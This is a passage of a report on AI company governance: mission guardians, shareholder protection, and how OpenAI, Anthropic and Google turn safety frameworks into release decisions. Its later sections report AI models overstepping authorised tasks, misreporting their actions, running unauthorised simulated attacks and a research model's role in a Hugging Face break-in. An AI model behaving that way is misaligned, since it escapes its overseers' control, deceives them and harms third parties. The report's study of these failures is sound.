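So the shareholder sells, even though they would prefer the company to stay responsible. Directors can foresee this and cut the social commitments themselves before a bidder appears.

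The *Harvard Law Review* chapter argues that private AI companies face a different danger. OpenAI and Anthropic limited their shareholders' power but gave valuable equity to employees and technology suppliers. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders" because they share investors' interest in profit and can also cripple the company by leaving. On this account, even a board fully protected from shareholder votes may be unable to resist them.

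This fits the OpenAI crisis closely, although the chapter describes its account of the motives there as speculative. It fits Ben & Jerry's poorly, because the owner defeated that board after its directors had fought for more than four years without drifting toward profit. It also fits DeepMind poorly, because insiders asked for independence and the owner refused. Google's employees did help bring down the ethics council, but they objected to a member's values and had no obvious financial reason to want the council gone.

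The cases support a narrower claim, that whoever supplies something the company cannot replace can override its guardians. At OpenAI those suppliers were the staff and Microsoft, and at DeepMind the supplier was Google. Suppliers may have motives other than money. For example, employees who cared deeply about safety could threaten to quit to defend a mission.

The chapter considers two ways to change what superstakeholders want. A developer could give staff more shares if it meets safety targets, and an outside body such as Anthropic's trust could judge the results. But share awards typically pay out after about three years, and some dangers may take longer to appear. A developer could also sell bonds that it would not have to repay if it met its social goals, and use the cash to pay staff and suppliers. But few investors would buy such bonds on the scale AI companies need.

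### Can guardians harm both investors and the mission?

Fried and Reiter, who study corporate law at Harvard, worry more that guardians will do too much than that they will give in to investors. They argue that missions such as benefiting humanity are too vague for guardians' pay to depend on success, and that investors can't dismiss guardians for failure. Nothing therefore stops guardians from taking a reckless step in the mission's name. Fried and Reiter call it "double trouble" when guardians hurt investors and also achieve the opposite of what the guardians wanted.

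Ben & Jerry's is Fried and Reiter's best example, because the directors had a specific aim and ended up further from it. (Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a private arbitration linked to a dispute the paper covers.) But it isn't clear that the directors were pursuing the mission they had been given. Fried and Reiter note that the company's historical priorities were causes such as sustainable farming and charity, and that its articles called the mission "nonpartisan". The case may be weaker evidence about guardians in general than about guardians who stretch their mandate.

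OpenAI's investors had a terrible weekend but didn't lose their money. The company was worth $80 billion three months later and $852 billion by 2026. Still, the directors took an enormous risk with other people's investments by endangering the company, and that is a fair complaint even though the company survived.

The damage to OpenAI's mission is harder to establish. Altman returned, most of the directors who had tried to check him left, and Sutskever and Murati later founded competing companies. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones. But some of the researchers who left might have done so anyway, and nobody knows how OpenAI would have behaved if the board had not acted. Fried and Reiter say only that the company "may well" have become less safe.

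They also doubt that either crisis would have happened under ordinary directors who answered to investors, and they are probably right. DeepMind had such an arrangement and avoided any public crisis, but it had no independent body that could have overruled Google. Investors have good reason to want to avoid such crises, but avoiding them does little to reassure people worried about catastrophic risks.

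Fried and Reiter recommend letting a supermajority of investors remove the guardians, as Anthropic's original trust terms did. This would make a repeat of November 2023 less likely, but it would also weaken the guardians when profit and safety conflict.

### Successes may be invisible

The threat of removal can restrain guardians even if no one carries it out, and the guardians' own powers should restrain executives in the same way. Executives who expect a veto may drop a plan before outsiders hear of it.

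Ben & Jerry's offers one possible example. In 2008 its chief executive proposed closing the factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The board objected that the closure would devastate the local economy, and Unilever agreed to keep the factory open. This account comes from the board's lawsuit against Unilever, so it isn't neutral. Still, the arrangement lasted two decades without an open break, and there may have been other quiet compromises.

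Public fights are a biased sample for another reason. If both sides can predict who would win, the weaker side usually gives way in private. Open conflict is more likely when someone has misjudged their strength, as OpenAI's directors apparently did. Judging guardians only by public fights therefore leaves out the disputes that were settled privately.

But deterrence is a weak defense of a guardian that never acts if no evidence could count against it. Such a guardian might be feared or useless, and outsiders can't tell which from its inaction alone. Minutes, published reports or testimony showing that executives changed a plan because of the guardian would help them tell.

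The numbers are also tiny. Fried and Reiter count only three companies with guardians of this kind, and only OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's had guardians whom investors could not remove. If each such arrangement had an independent probability *p* of ending in a public crisis, the chance that both would do so is:

*p* × *p* = *p*²

We would see crises at both companies one time in four if the crisis rate were 50%, and about one time in eleven if it were 30%. The Ben & Jerry's board also lasted about 21 years before its crisis, and OpenAI's mixed structure lasted between four and five. That is two crises in roughly 26 company-years, or one every 13 years, which would alarm an investor but doesn't prove that guardians always fail.

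Widening the sample is also difficult. Fried and Reiter exclude Patagonia and Mozilla because those companies have no outside investors. They exclude Hershey, controlled by a trust, and Novo Nordisk, controlled by a foundation, because the missions there mostly agree with investors' interests. These exclusions are reasonable, since none of those guardians has to fight investors over the company's basic purpose, but they leave too few comparable cases to estimate how often the arrangement works.

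### Why formal authority wasn't enough

A guardian's formal authority is what the legal documents allow it to do, and its usable power is what it can do without having to reverse the decision a few days later. OpenAI's directors had almost complete formal authority but very little usable power, because they were short of information, allies, legitimacy, money and a credible successor.

The independent directors got most of their information from two executives, Sutskever and Murati. Sutskever had spent a year gathering evidence, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), and he sent the directors a 52-page memo. But he testified that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati, and that he had not checked several claims with the people involved. In the memo, he accused Altman of misrepresenting a colleague's view on whether the GPT-4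 Turbo model needed an internal safety review. He later acknowledged that he hadn't known Altman's position on the review. An investigation before the firing could have tested such claims, but WilmerHale didn't start investigating until December, after Altman had returned.

The directors understandably kept their plans secret, because Sutskever feared that Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear if he learned of them. But the secrecy kept the board from winning over staff or Microsoft before it acted. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called the episode "amateur city" and testified that he couldn't get clear answers from the directors, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. A board in this position can't consult everyone, but it could prepare evidence to show key people within hours of acting.

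Such evidence would also have helped with legitimacy, because a guardian needs others to believe both that it has the facts and that the matter is part of its job. David Schizer, a nonprofit law expert whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said that a board may properly dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing the mission. Employees had to trust that this was what had happened. The directors of Ben & Jerry's did publish their reason, but many people didn't accept that it was the directors' job to take a position on the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians.

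Money limited all the guardians in these cases. The Ben & Jerry's directors had a veto over the brand but did not control the company's money, and Unilever could afford years of litigation. OpenAI's directors controlled the company's accounts but depended on Microsoft for computing power. An AI guardian would be harder to pressure if its developer had contracts guaranteeing computing power through a change of leadership, or if the guardian had its own funds for lawyers and investigators.

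OpenAI's directors also had no settled plan for who would run the company next. Murati, their first choice, wanted Altman back, and they replaced her within two days. The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival. Drew, in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, reports Sutskever's testimony that Anthropic was initially excited about the merger. Sutskever also recalled that other directors supported it more than he did, which Toner has publicly denied, according to the Marketing AI Institute. The talks soon collapsed, and employees had to choose between joining Altman at Microsoft and staying under a new chief executive whom most of them had never worked with.

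## Does protection from shareholders make a company act for the long term?

There are too few AI developers with mission guardians to study statistically, but many other companies protect managers from shareholders. Some are owned by foundations, some give founders extra votes, and some make directors hard to replace. Protected companies often borrow less, and some last longer, but their shareholders don't reliably do better. Researchers have rarely measured how people outside these companies fare.

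| Protection | Survival and planning | Shareholders' returns | Benefit to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation as owner | Longer survival, less debt | Similar profits, slower growth | Better ratings, little direct evidence |
| Unequal votes | No clear gain in survival | Mixed; early advantage fades | Hardly studied |
| Staggered board | More research at young firms | Higher value at young firms, disputed elsewhere | Hardly studied |
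| PBC status | Less debt, too few cases to judge survival | No clear difference | Hardly studied |

A long horizon, good returns for shareholders and benefits for customers don't always occur together. A tobacco company that spends 20 years building a new market has a long horizon and may reward its shareholders well, but it harms its customers.

### Strong founders can demand control

Founders of very promising companies can insist on extra votes, which founders of weak companies usually can't do, because investors will accept poor terms for a chance to buy into a promising company. Companies with powerful founders may therefore do well for reasons unrelated to that power, a problem called selection bias.

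Suppose that 20 of 100 founders are exceptional and earn investors 20% a year, while the other 80 earn 5%, whatever the voting rules. Investors grant control to 15 of the exceptional founders and five of the others. The average returns are then:

- with founder control: (15 × 20% + 5 × 5%) ÷ 20 = 16.3%
- without it: (5 × 20% + 75 × 5%) ÷ 80 = 5.9%

Control appears to add ten percentage points a year, although in this example it adds nothing.

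Researchers try to correct for this by pairing each protected company with a similar unprotected one. They can match size and industry, but a founder's talent is much harder to match. A law that imposes protection on companies that didn't choose it provides better evidence, and Massachusetts passed one in 1990.

### Companies owned by foundations

Foundation-owned companies employ about 5% of Denmark's workforce. They include the brewer Carlsberg and the drug company Novo Nordisk, whose foundation has used substantial profits to fund Danish universities, hospitals and research.

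*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 foundation-owned Danish firms with about 50,000 others between 2003 and 2012. The foundation-owned firms had more stable owners and less debt, financing 52% of their assets with shareholders' money, compared with 42% at the other firms. They also had an estimated 30% chance of surviving beyond 40 years, compared with 10% for the others.

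The survival figures make foundation ownership look better than it is. A founder might typically hand over a company when it is about 30 years old, so companies that failed young never became foundation-owned. A fairer comparison starts at age 30. About 70% of the foundation-owned companies that reached 30 also reached 60, compared with 20% of the others. That gap is still large, but founders may choose foundations for companies that are already stable, which Thomsen and colleagues think is very likely. They also found no significant difference between foundation-owned and family-owned firms in how often companies closed or merged.

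The evidence on everyday decisions is weaker. On an index of long-term behavior that runs from 0 to 1, foundation-owned firms averaged 0.48 and others 0.46. Among larger firms, the foundation-owned ones scored lower on investment, though the data on research spending were poor. Foundation-owned firms generally kept managers longer, but that difference disappeared after a year of losses.

Thomsen and colleagues didn't test whether long-term behavior improved companies' performance. Foundation-owned companies tend to be about as profitable as listed companies with ordinary investors, but they take less risk and grow more slowly. That might suit an investor who wants steady income but probably not one hoping for rapid growth.

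IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* describes a comparison across 28 countries in which foundation-owned companies scored 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points higher on environmental, social and governance ratings. One of the researchers wrote the article, and such ratings can reward good policies as well as good results. Interested parties also fund some of the research in this field. For example, the Carlsberg Foundation's *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations* describes a project on foundations like itself.

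### Shares with unequal votes

The finance professor Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, tracked 9,253 US companies for up to three years after they went public between 1980 and 2024. The last column compares each group with older companies of similar size and valuation.

| Companies | Number | Average return | Difference from similar companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, unequal votes | 309 | 42.7% | +18.6 points |
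| Technology, one class of shares | 3,025 | 19.7% | −2.4 points |
| Other industries, unequal votes | 615 | 22.9% | −12.1 points |
| Other industries, one class of shares | 5,304 | 17.0% | −13.8 points |

Investors in technology companies did much better on average when founders or other insiders had extra votes. In other industries, the voting structure made little difference.

MSCI's *The Performance Record of Control Skew in US IPOs* (2026), by contrast, found worse returns at companies whose shares carry unequal votes. MSCI, which sells stock indexes, studied US companies that raised at least $1 billion in offerings between 2011 and 2021, and followed them to the end of 2025. The median company with unequal votes trailed the market by 22.4 percentage points a year, compared with 16 for the median company with equal votes. Among companies with full price data, share prices fell more than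 70% from their peak at some point for 79% of those with unequal votes and 50% of those with equal votes.

Part of the disagreement may come from the difference between averages and medians. If nine stocks each lose 30% and a tenth gains 600%, the average return is a gain of 33% but the median is a loss of 30%. The average matters to a fund that buys every offering, and the median to someone who buys one stock. MSCI also studied fewer and larger companies over a different period. Only four of its 30 companies with unequal votes, including Meta, beat the market, compared with six of the 30 with equal votes.

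The valuation of companies with unequal votes also depends on their age. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2022) compares 563 companies that had unequal votes with 563 matched companies that didn't, using Tobin's Q, roughly a company's market value divided by the book value of its assets. In the year they went public, Q averaged 3.20 for companies with unequal votes and 2.81 for the others, a premium of 14%. Seven to nine years later, the companies with unequal votes had a lower Q than their matches.

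Cremers and colleagues explain this with a simple sum:

Q with unequal votes = Q with equal votes + V + A

V is the value of protecting a founder's vision, and A is the loss from letting the founder escape accountability, so A is negative. Adjusted for other differences between the companies, V + A is estimated at about +0.32 in the first year and −0.23 from the ninth year onward.

Founders often sell stock over time but keep their votes. A founder who controls a company while owning 5% of it bears only $5 million of the cost of a $100 million vanity project. Yet only about 20% of companies with unequal voting rights gave them up within ten years.

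The same arithmetic can make restraint cheaper for the founder. In the earlier example of the risky model, if the company gave up $2 billion, this founder would lose $100 million, whereas a founder who owned half the company would lose $1 billion. A small stake gives a controlling founder more freedom to follow their values, whatever those are.

Cremers and colleagues think their results support letting outside shareholders vote, after about seven years, on whether to keep unequal voting rights. That would help investors stuck with a founder who no longer runs the company well. At an AI developer, it could also remove a founder's protection just as caution began to cost the company money.

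Selection bias remains a serious problem, as Cremers and colleagues acknowledge, because the companies able to demand unequal voting rights may have been those that investors already valued highly. The evidence on survival is also weak, because companies with unequal voting rights were not significantly more likely to survive for eight years than the companies they were matched with.

### A law that imposed staggered boards

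In March 1990 the British company BTR made a hostile bid for Norton, a Massachusetts maker of sandpaper and ceramics. It offered 50% more than Norton's share price a month earlier. Norton had a poison pill, which lets other shareholders buy new stock at a discount if a bidder acquires a large block without the board's approval. BTR therefore tried to replace the board.

Norton's managers asked the state for help. Within weeks, legislators required Massachusetts companies to stagger their boards, so that only a third of directors came up for election each year, as at Anthropic. That meant BTR could no longer win control of Norton's board at the next annual meeting. Governor Michael Dukakis praised Norton's victory in a second "War of Independence". Less than two weeks later, Norton agreed to sell itself to a French company for a higher price.

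*Can Staggered Boards Improve Value?* (Daines, Li and Wang, 2021) compared 57 companies that the law affected with 114 similar companies elsewhere. Over the next seven years, the law raised Tobin's Q by an average of 14.3%. The affected companies also invested more in research, obtained more patents and became more profitable. The gains were concentrated in young companies and those that spent heavily on research.

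This is the strongest evidence that protection itself can help, because the companies hadn't chosen it. But most of them were small, and about half were in information technology. When Daines and colleagues looked at large, mature companies in another dataset, those with staggered boards had lower values, though that comparison is open to selection bias.

Other researchers disagree about the overall effect. Cremers, Litov and Sepe (2017) also linked staggered boards to higher value at innovative companies. Cohen and Wang (2017), in *Reexamining Staggered Boards and Shareholder Value*, defended earlier evidence that investors see them as harmful. That evidence came from stock prices after two Delaware court rulings in 2010, so it measures investors' immediate reactions, not what companies did over the following years. Large investors have mostly opposed staggered boards, and the number of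 S&P 500 companies with one fell from 300 in 2000 to 54 in 2020.

More patents may benefit society, but they don't show that a company has become more careful. An AI developer's board could use its protection from shareholders to invest for the long term either by testing a model for another six months or by building a more powerful one sooner.

### Companies that became PBCs

PBCs have traded on US stock markets only since 2017. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (Dammann, 2024) counted 19 by the end of 2023, excluding one shell company, and compared the 17 that had financial data with 340 matched ordinary companies. The PBCs had less debt and paid lower dividends, but their profitability wasn't significantly different. With so few PBCs, the study could have missed all but large effects.

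He also read their certificates of incorporation. Some had several provisions that strengthened the company's commitment to its mission, while others had none. Fisch and Solomon (2021), in *The “Value” of a Public Benefit Corporation*, argue that the PBC form requires a stated purpose but otherwise changes little about who controls the company. If so, there is no reason to expect big differences in behavior.

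Veeva, which sells software to drug makers, is the best-known company to convert to a public benefit corporation (PBC). It did so in February 2021 with the support of 99% of voting shareholders, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Veeva Systems converts to a public benefit corporation* (2021). The vote suggests that investors expected to lose little. Veeva's general counsel told ImpactAlpha that the company didn't see the change as a trade-off with financial performance.

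Miseta (2021) reports that Veeva's stated purpose was to make the industries it serves more productive and to create good jobs. Making customers more productive also helps the company sell software. Veeva's stock had risen 14-fold since 2013, but mostly before it became a public benefit corporation (PBC), so its success can't be evidence for the benefits of PBC status.

Veeva's shares also had unequal voting rights. The company had about 136 million ordinary shares and 15 million shares with ten votes each, according to Mondaq's *In a first, a traditional corporation converts to a PBC*. The ten-vote shares carried about 52% of the votes, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the PBC form from that of insider control.

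There is a little more evidence from private companies, where a social mission may help a company raise money without helping it survive. *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy* (Chen and Mezzanotti, 2026) found that Delaware PBCs raised venture capital at twice the rate of ordinary corporations, partly because some investors wanted to support social goals. But *Social Mission and Startup Survival* (Staples and Sharma, 2026), which followed Californian companies founded in 2012 and 2013, found that benefit corporations were slightly less likely to survive.

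### What can Zuckerberg, Musk and Google's founders decide alone?

Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX, which owns xAI, protect their controllers from other shareholders but have no separate body to guard a mission. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, Elon Musk controls most of them at SpaceX, and each runs his company. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have together held just over half of Alphabet's votes, though neither is its chief executive. If Page and Brin disagreed, other shareholders could decide the outcome.

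A shareholder with a majority of the votes can generally choose the board, block a sale of the company and, with that board's approval, change the certificate of incorporation. Shareholders don't vote on model releases. Other shareholders couldn't remove Zuckerberg for deciding to release a model that his safety staff considered dangerous, or for holding back a profitable one.

The law still limits what controllers can do. They can't simply take the company's money, and courts can examine deals in which a controller has interests on both sides, as Musk did when SpaceX absorbed xAI. Regulators can fine the company, and people it harms can sue. Staff can leave, and controllers lose money when the share price falls. These pressures can encourage caution, but they don't make anyone responsible for protecting humanity's interests inside the company.

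Founder control allows a company to make long-term bets. Meta has lost tens of billions of dollars on virtual reality while investors complained, and a chief executive without that control might have had to stop. Whether or not the bet was wise, it had little to do with protecting people outside the company.

Founders who control a company can keep its promises despite pressure from shareholders, but they can also drop them. In 2025, Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons, even though its founders had enough votes to stop other shareholders from replacing the board. The company may have changed its mind or responded to competition. Google had also refused DeepMind's request for independence, and xAI gave up its benefit status under Musk.

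Google first sold shares to the public in 2004 and Meta in 2012, so both are well past the age at which unequal votes usually become a disadvantage. Both have still been enormously successful, so averages are a poor guide to how a particular company will do. SpaceX, by contrast, listed only in June 2026. Anthropic's founders gained similar protection through their Class F share, but its trust still elects most of the board.

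### Pressure from people without votes

Danish foundations can be patient partly because their companies don't need much outside money. Thomsen and colleagues caution that foundation ownership suits companies that can pay for a large part of their own growth. Developers of advanced AI, by contrast, must commit huge sums to chips and data centers before they know what their next model will earn.

Those commitments can create pressure even if the suppliers have no votes. If the board delays a release, the revenue arrives later but the bills are still due. The developer may then need to borrow or sell more shares, and lenders and investors can ask for a faster schedule. Extra votes stop them from replacing the directors but don't oblige them to provide money.

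Anthropic's figures show how long it could hold out. If it had no revenue at all and kept meeting its commitments at the current rate of $70.7 billion a year, the $117 billion from its public offering would last:

$117 billion ÷ $70.7 billion = 1.65 years, or about 20 months

This leaves out salaries and many other costs, but also all revenue from existing models. Delaying one model by a few months therefore looks affordable. A long halt to all new models would be much harder to afford, especially if customers moved to a competitor.

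Alphabet and Meta have advertising businesses that help pay for their AI, and xAI can draw on SpaceX's money. This funding makes them less dependent on outsiders than a developer that sells only AI, though the advantage shrinks as computing costs rise. It also makes their AI units depend on the parent company, which can cut a unit's budget without buying any voting shares.

Suppliers don't always want a developer to move faster. Google sells computing to Anthropic and owns some of its stock, but also competes with it. A delay at Anthropic could hurt Google's investment but also send customers to Google's own models.

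A developer that wants to be able to delay a release could keep a large cash reserve or negotiate contracts that let it postpone deliveries and payments. Suppliers would charge more for that flexibility, and investors could reasonably object to leaving billions of dollars unused. But without some financial slack, a board might have the legal right to stop a release and still be unable to pay for the delay.

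## How do stated values reach the decision to train or release a model?

A board that can delay a model still has to know when to do so. A mission like "benefit humanity" is too broad to decide this, so developers translate it into narrower rules in their safety frameworks. Twelve developers have published such a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models.

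Developers put a stated value into practice in about six steps. For example, "avoid catastrophic harm" becomes a category of harm, a capability threshold, a test, a required safeguard, a decision by a named person and a written record. Part of the value can be lost at any step, usually because someone has to make a judgment call. In 2026 OpenAI took its Astra models through all six steps because it feared they could carry out serious cyberattacks.

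### Which harms count

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, tracks three categories of harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. To qualify, a harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either sudden or impossible to repair. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

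The $500 billion disaster in the earlier example would therefore count. A hundred separate accidents costing $5 billion each would do the same damage, but none of them would count individually.

Developers can also change their lists of dangers. According to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025), OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in its 2025 revision and left it to the company's rules for users. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which does cover harmful manipulation. OpenAI now has two lists of dangers and two definitions of catastrophic risk, and the law seems to have brought back a category the company had dropped.

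Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 from July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage important work, and one concerns AI that automates research. Cyberattacks have no threshold of their own, although they were the reason OpenAI slowed down its most advanced model. Anthropic restricts them through its usage rules, but the same value still led the two companies to different lists of thresholds.

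### Where the line is, and how to test for it

OpenAI has two thresholds in each category. It won't release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At "Critical" it also requires safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines a model as Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

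Thresholds become harder to define when the danger is a trend. One of Anthropic's tests for automated research is whether AI has doubled the rate of AI progress. Suppose that computing power and better methods each normally contribute a threefold gain per year:

3 × 3 = 9 times per year

Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one:

9 × 9 = 81 times per year

In July Anthropic clarified that the overall rate of progress has to rise. If progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI tools, and the tools brought it back to ninefold, they would have doubled the rate, but the threshold still wouldn't be met because progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic requires this because it wants to catch a runaway acceleration, which it admits has been difficult to define. A model can also meet the threshold by being able to replace all of the company's research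 scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

A developer then has to find out whether a model has crossed the threshold. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra's early test results were so strong that it could not rule out a Critical rating. It tightened security without waiting for a firm result, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work that didn't meet the stricter standard. OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1.

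In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached the research threshold then in force, but wrote that ruling this out required judgments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage. Both companies' responses were reasonable, but OpenAI treated doubt as a reason to apply the stricter rule, while Anthropic made a judgment call and explained it.

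Tests can also underestimate what a model can do. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had not let models reason step by step or keep the best of several attempts, though a determined attacker would use both techniques.

Rare behavior is another problem. Imagine a model that does something dangerous in one task out of 10,000. The chance that 1,000 independent tests all miss it is:

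(1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

If customers then give the model 10 million similar tasks, it will do the dangerous thing about 1,000 times. Good testers improve the odds of catching rare failures by looking for the situations most likely to cause trouble, but a clean result is still weaker evidence about those failures than it appears.

### How much protection is enough

OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Anthropic wants a strong argument that a catastrophe won't happen. An engineer couldn't tell from either standard when to stop. Anthropic gave up fixed lists of controls for future models because it found them too rigid.

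Anthropic also separates what it thinks the industry should do from what it promises to do alone. For models that could replace scarce experts in designing new biological weapons, it recommends that developers be able to keep out even well-funded attackers. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats.

Anthropic argues that a developer that stops alone may only hand the lead to less careful rivals and lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. This is a serious argument, and investors will probably find it persuasive too. But it means Anthropic can believe a safeguard is necessary without having promised to use it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz concludes that the policy depends on trust, because Anthropic can change it at any time.

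Safeguards also use resources that a developer could sell. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A manager who wants a cheaper safeguard can always point to a figure like that, while the benefit is harder to show because it is an accident that didn't happen.

### Who makes the decision

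| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends | Safety Advisory Group of senior staff | Internal experts, who draft a risk report | Staff who prepare a safety case |
| Decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal governance body |
| Is told | The SSC, which oversees the decisions | The board and the LTBT, after approval | No mission guardian exists |
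| Can overrule | The SSC | The board; the LTBT only by replacing directors | Google's management and Alphabet's board |

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the person who runs the business also makes the final safety decision unless someone intervenes. That person usually knows the most and can act within hours. But at OpenAI the Safety Advisory Group has no veto, so Altman could reject its advice and his decision would stand unless the SSC used its power to stop the release.

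The *Responsible Scaling Policy* partly settles who decides on a dangerous release, a question Anthropic's prospectus left open. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of applying the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether training and release can go ahead. The board and the trust receive the report and the decision afterwards.

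They must approve in advance only if Anthropic's case depends heavily on "marginal risk", which means comparing its models with those of rivals. If five developers all sell models that give an attacker the same help, each can truthfully argue that withdrawing its own model would change almost nothing, although the danger would disappear if all five withdrew theirs. Requiring more approval for this argument makes sense because every developer can use it at once.

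The weak point is deciding when that argument plays a "major role". The Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for interpreting the policy, so one of the two executives whose decision would need approval also helps decide whether it does. As a check, the trustees have been entitled to regular briefings since April 2026 and can demand an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers.

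An outside review is otherwise required only if the report covers a model that has reached the research threshold and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that outsiders can't judge it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research center GovAI, calls that threshold a very high bar.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has been through four versions since May 2024. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that Google can't deploy a model broadly until an internal body has approved a written safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough. On paper this is stricter than OpenAI's arrangement, because the approval is binding and comes before deployment, but everyone involved works for Google. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, welcomes the latest version's tougher security standard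 but finds its new governance section thin and its outside accountability limited.

### What goes on the record

Written records let other people check a decision later. When OpenAI releases an advanced model, it publishes a system card that summarizes the model's abilities and test results. Anthropic also publishes risk reports every three to six months, in which it has to explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. At least 200 of its employees see the full text. They can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation.

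Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's public record is complete. Anthropic doesn't issue its regular risk reports with each release, though it publishes a separate analysis when a new model is significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. It also leaves sensitive details out of the public versions. Much of what the public knows about misbehaving models at OpenAI comes from incident reports. Any employee can propose publishing one, but if colleagues disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

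### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, after rating it Critical for cyberattacks and adding safeguards. The company planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes this second model as a major step forward at working without human help. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

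The bar concerned alignment, or whether a model behaves as its developer intends. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within the task it was authorized to do, and the other whether it honestly reported what it had done.

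Both evaluations measured what the model tends to do, whereas the capability thresholds in the *Preparedness Framework* measure what a model is able to do. GPT-6 Astra shows why the difference matters. The capability rules allowed its release once it had safeguards, but the UK's AI Security Institute found that it carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, including against targets it described as real. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the institute published this finding on the same day OpenAI shelved the model's successor. OpenAI based that decision on a standard that the public can't read.

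OpenAI hasn't published the score that a model needs, or how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short. If the rule is simply "no worse than the last model", it may be too weak. A developer can estimate the expected harm from bad behavior as:

number of tasks × rate of bad behavior × average damage each time

A new model that misbehaves at the same rate per task as the old one could still cause four times the harm if customers gave it twice as many tasks and its greater abilities doubled the damage from each incident.

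It is also unclear who stopped the release. Jain explained the decision, but OpenAI's framework assigned it to the chief executive or a delegate. No public account establishes whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended stopping the release, whether Altman hesitated, or whether the SSC was ready to intervene. The episode shows that OpenAI's process can stop a model, but not whether the SSC could overrule the chief executive.

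The decision had a commercial cost. It came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Cynics suggested that OpenAI wanted to make its technology sound powerful, but Jackson points out that investors had been reacting badly to safety scares, so raising another would be a strange way to attract them.

Still, this case was easier than some future ones may be. Customers don't want an assistant that ignores its instructions and lies about it, so safety and sales favored the same decision. OpenAI also had a recent model to keep selling, and it planned to build later versions on the same underlying model. A model that customers loved and that endangered only other people would be a harder case.

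OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. To show that the delay fixed the problem, the company would need to publish results for all three Astra models on the two evaluations that GPT-6.1 failed. This would also help investors, who can't predict when the next model will arrive without knowing what it has to pass.

Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that no private company should be making it, because a rival might decide differently. That is a good argument for regulation. Until governments can make such decisions, though, someone inside the company will make them, and it would help to know who does.

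### Models that stay inside the company

A company that decides not to release a model can still use it internally. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to control in tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

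The report relies on insiders, and it doesn't establish how dangerous any particular model is. But it shows that the company could obey a rule that covers only release and still use the model to write its code and design its successors. Anthropic acknowledged in response that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

The main model involved in the July break-in at Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's new safety measures.

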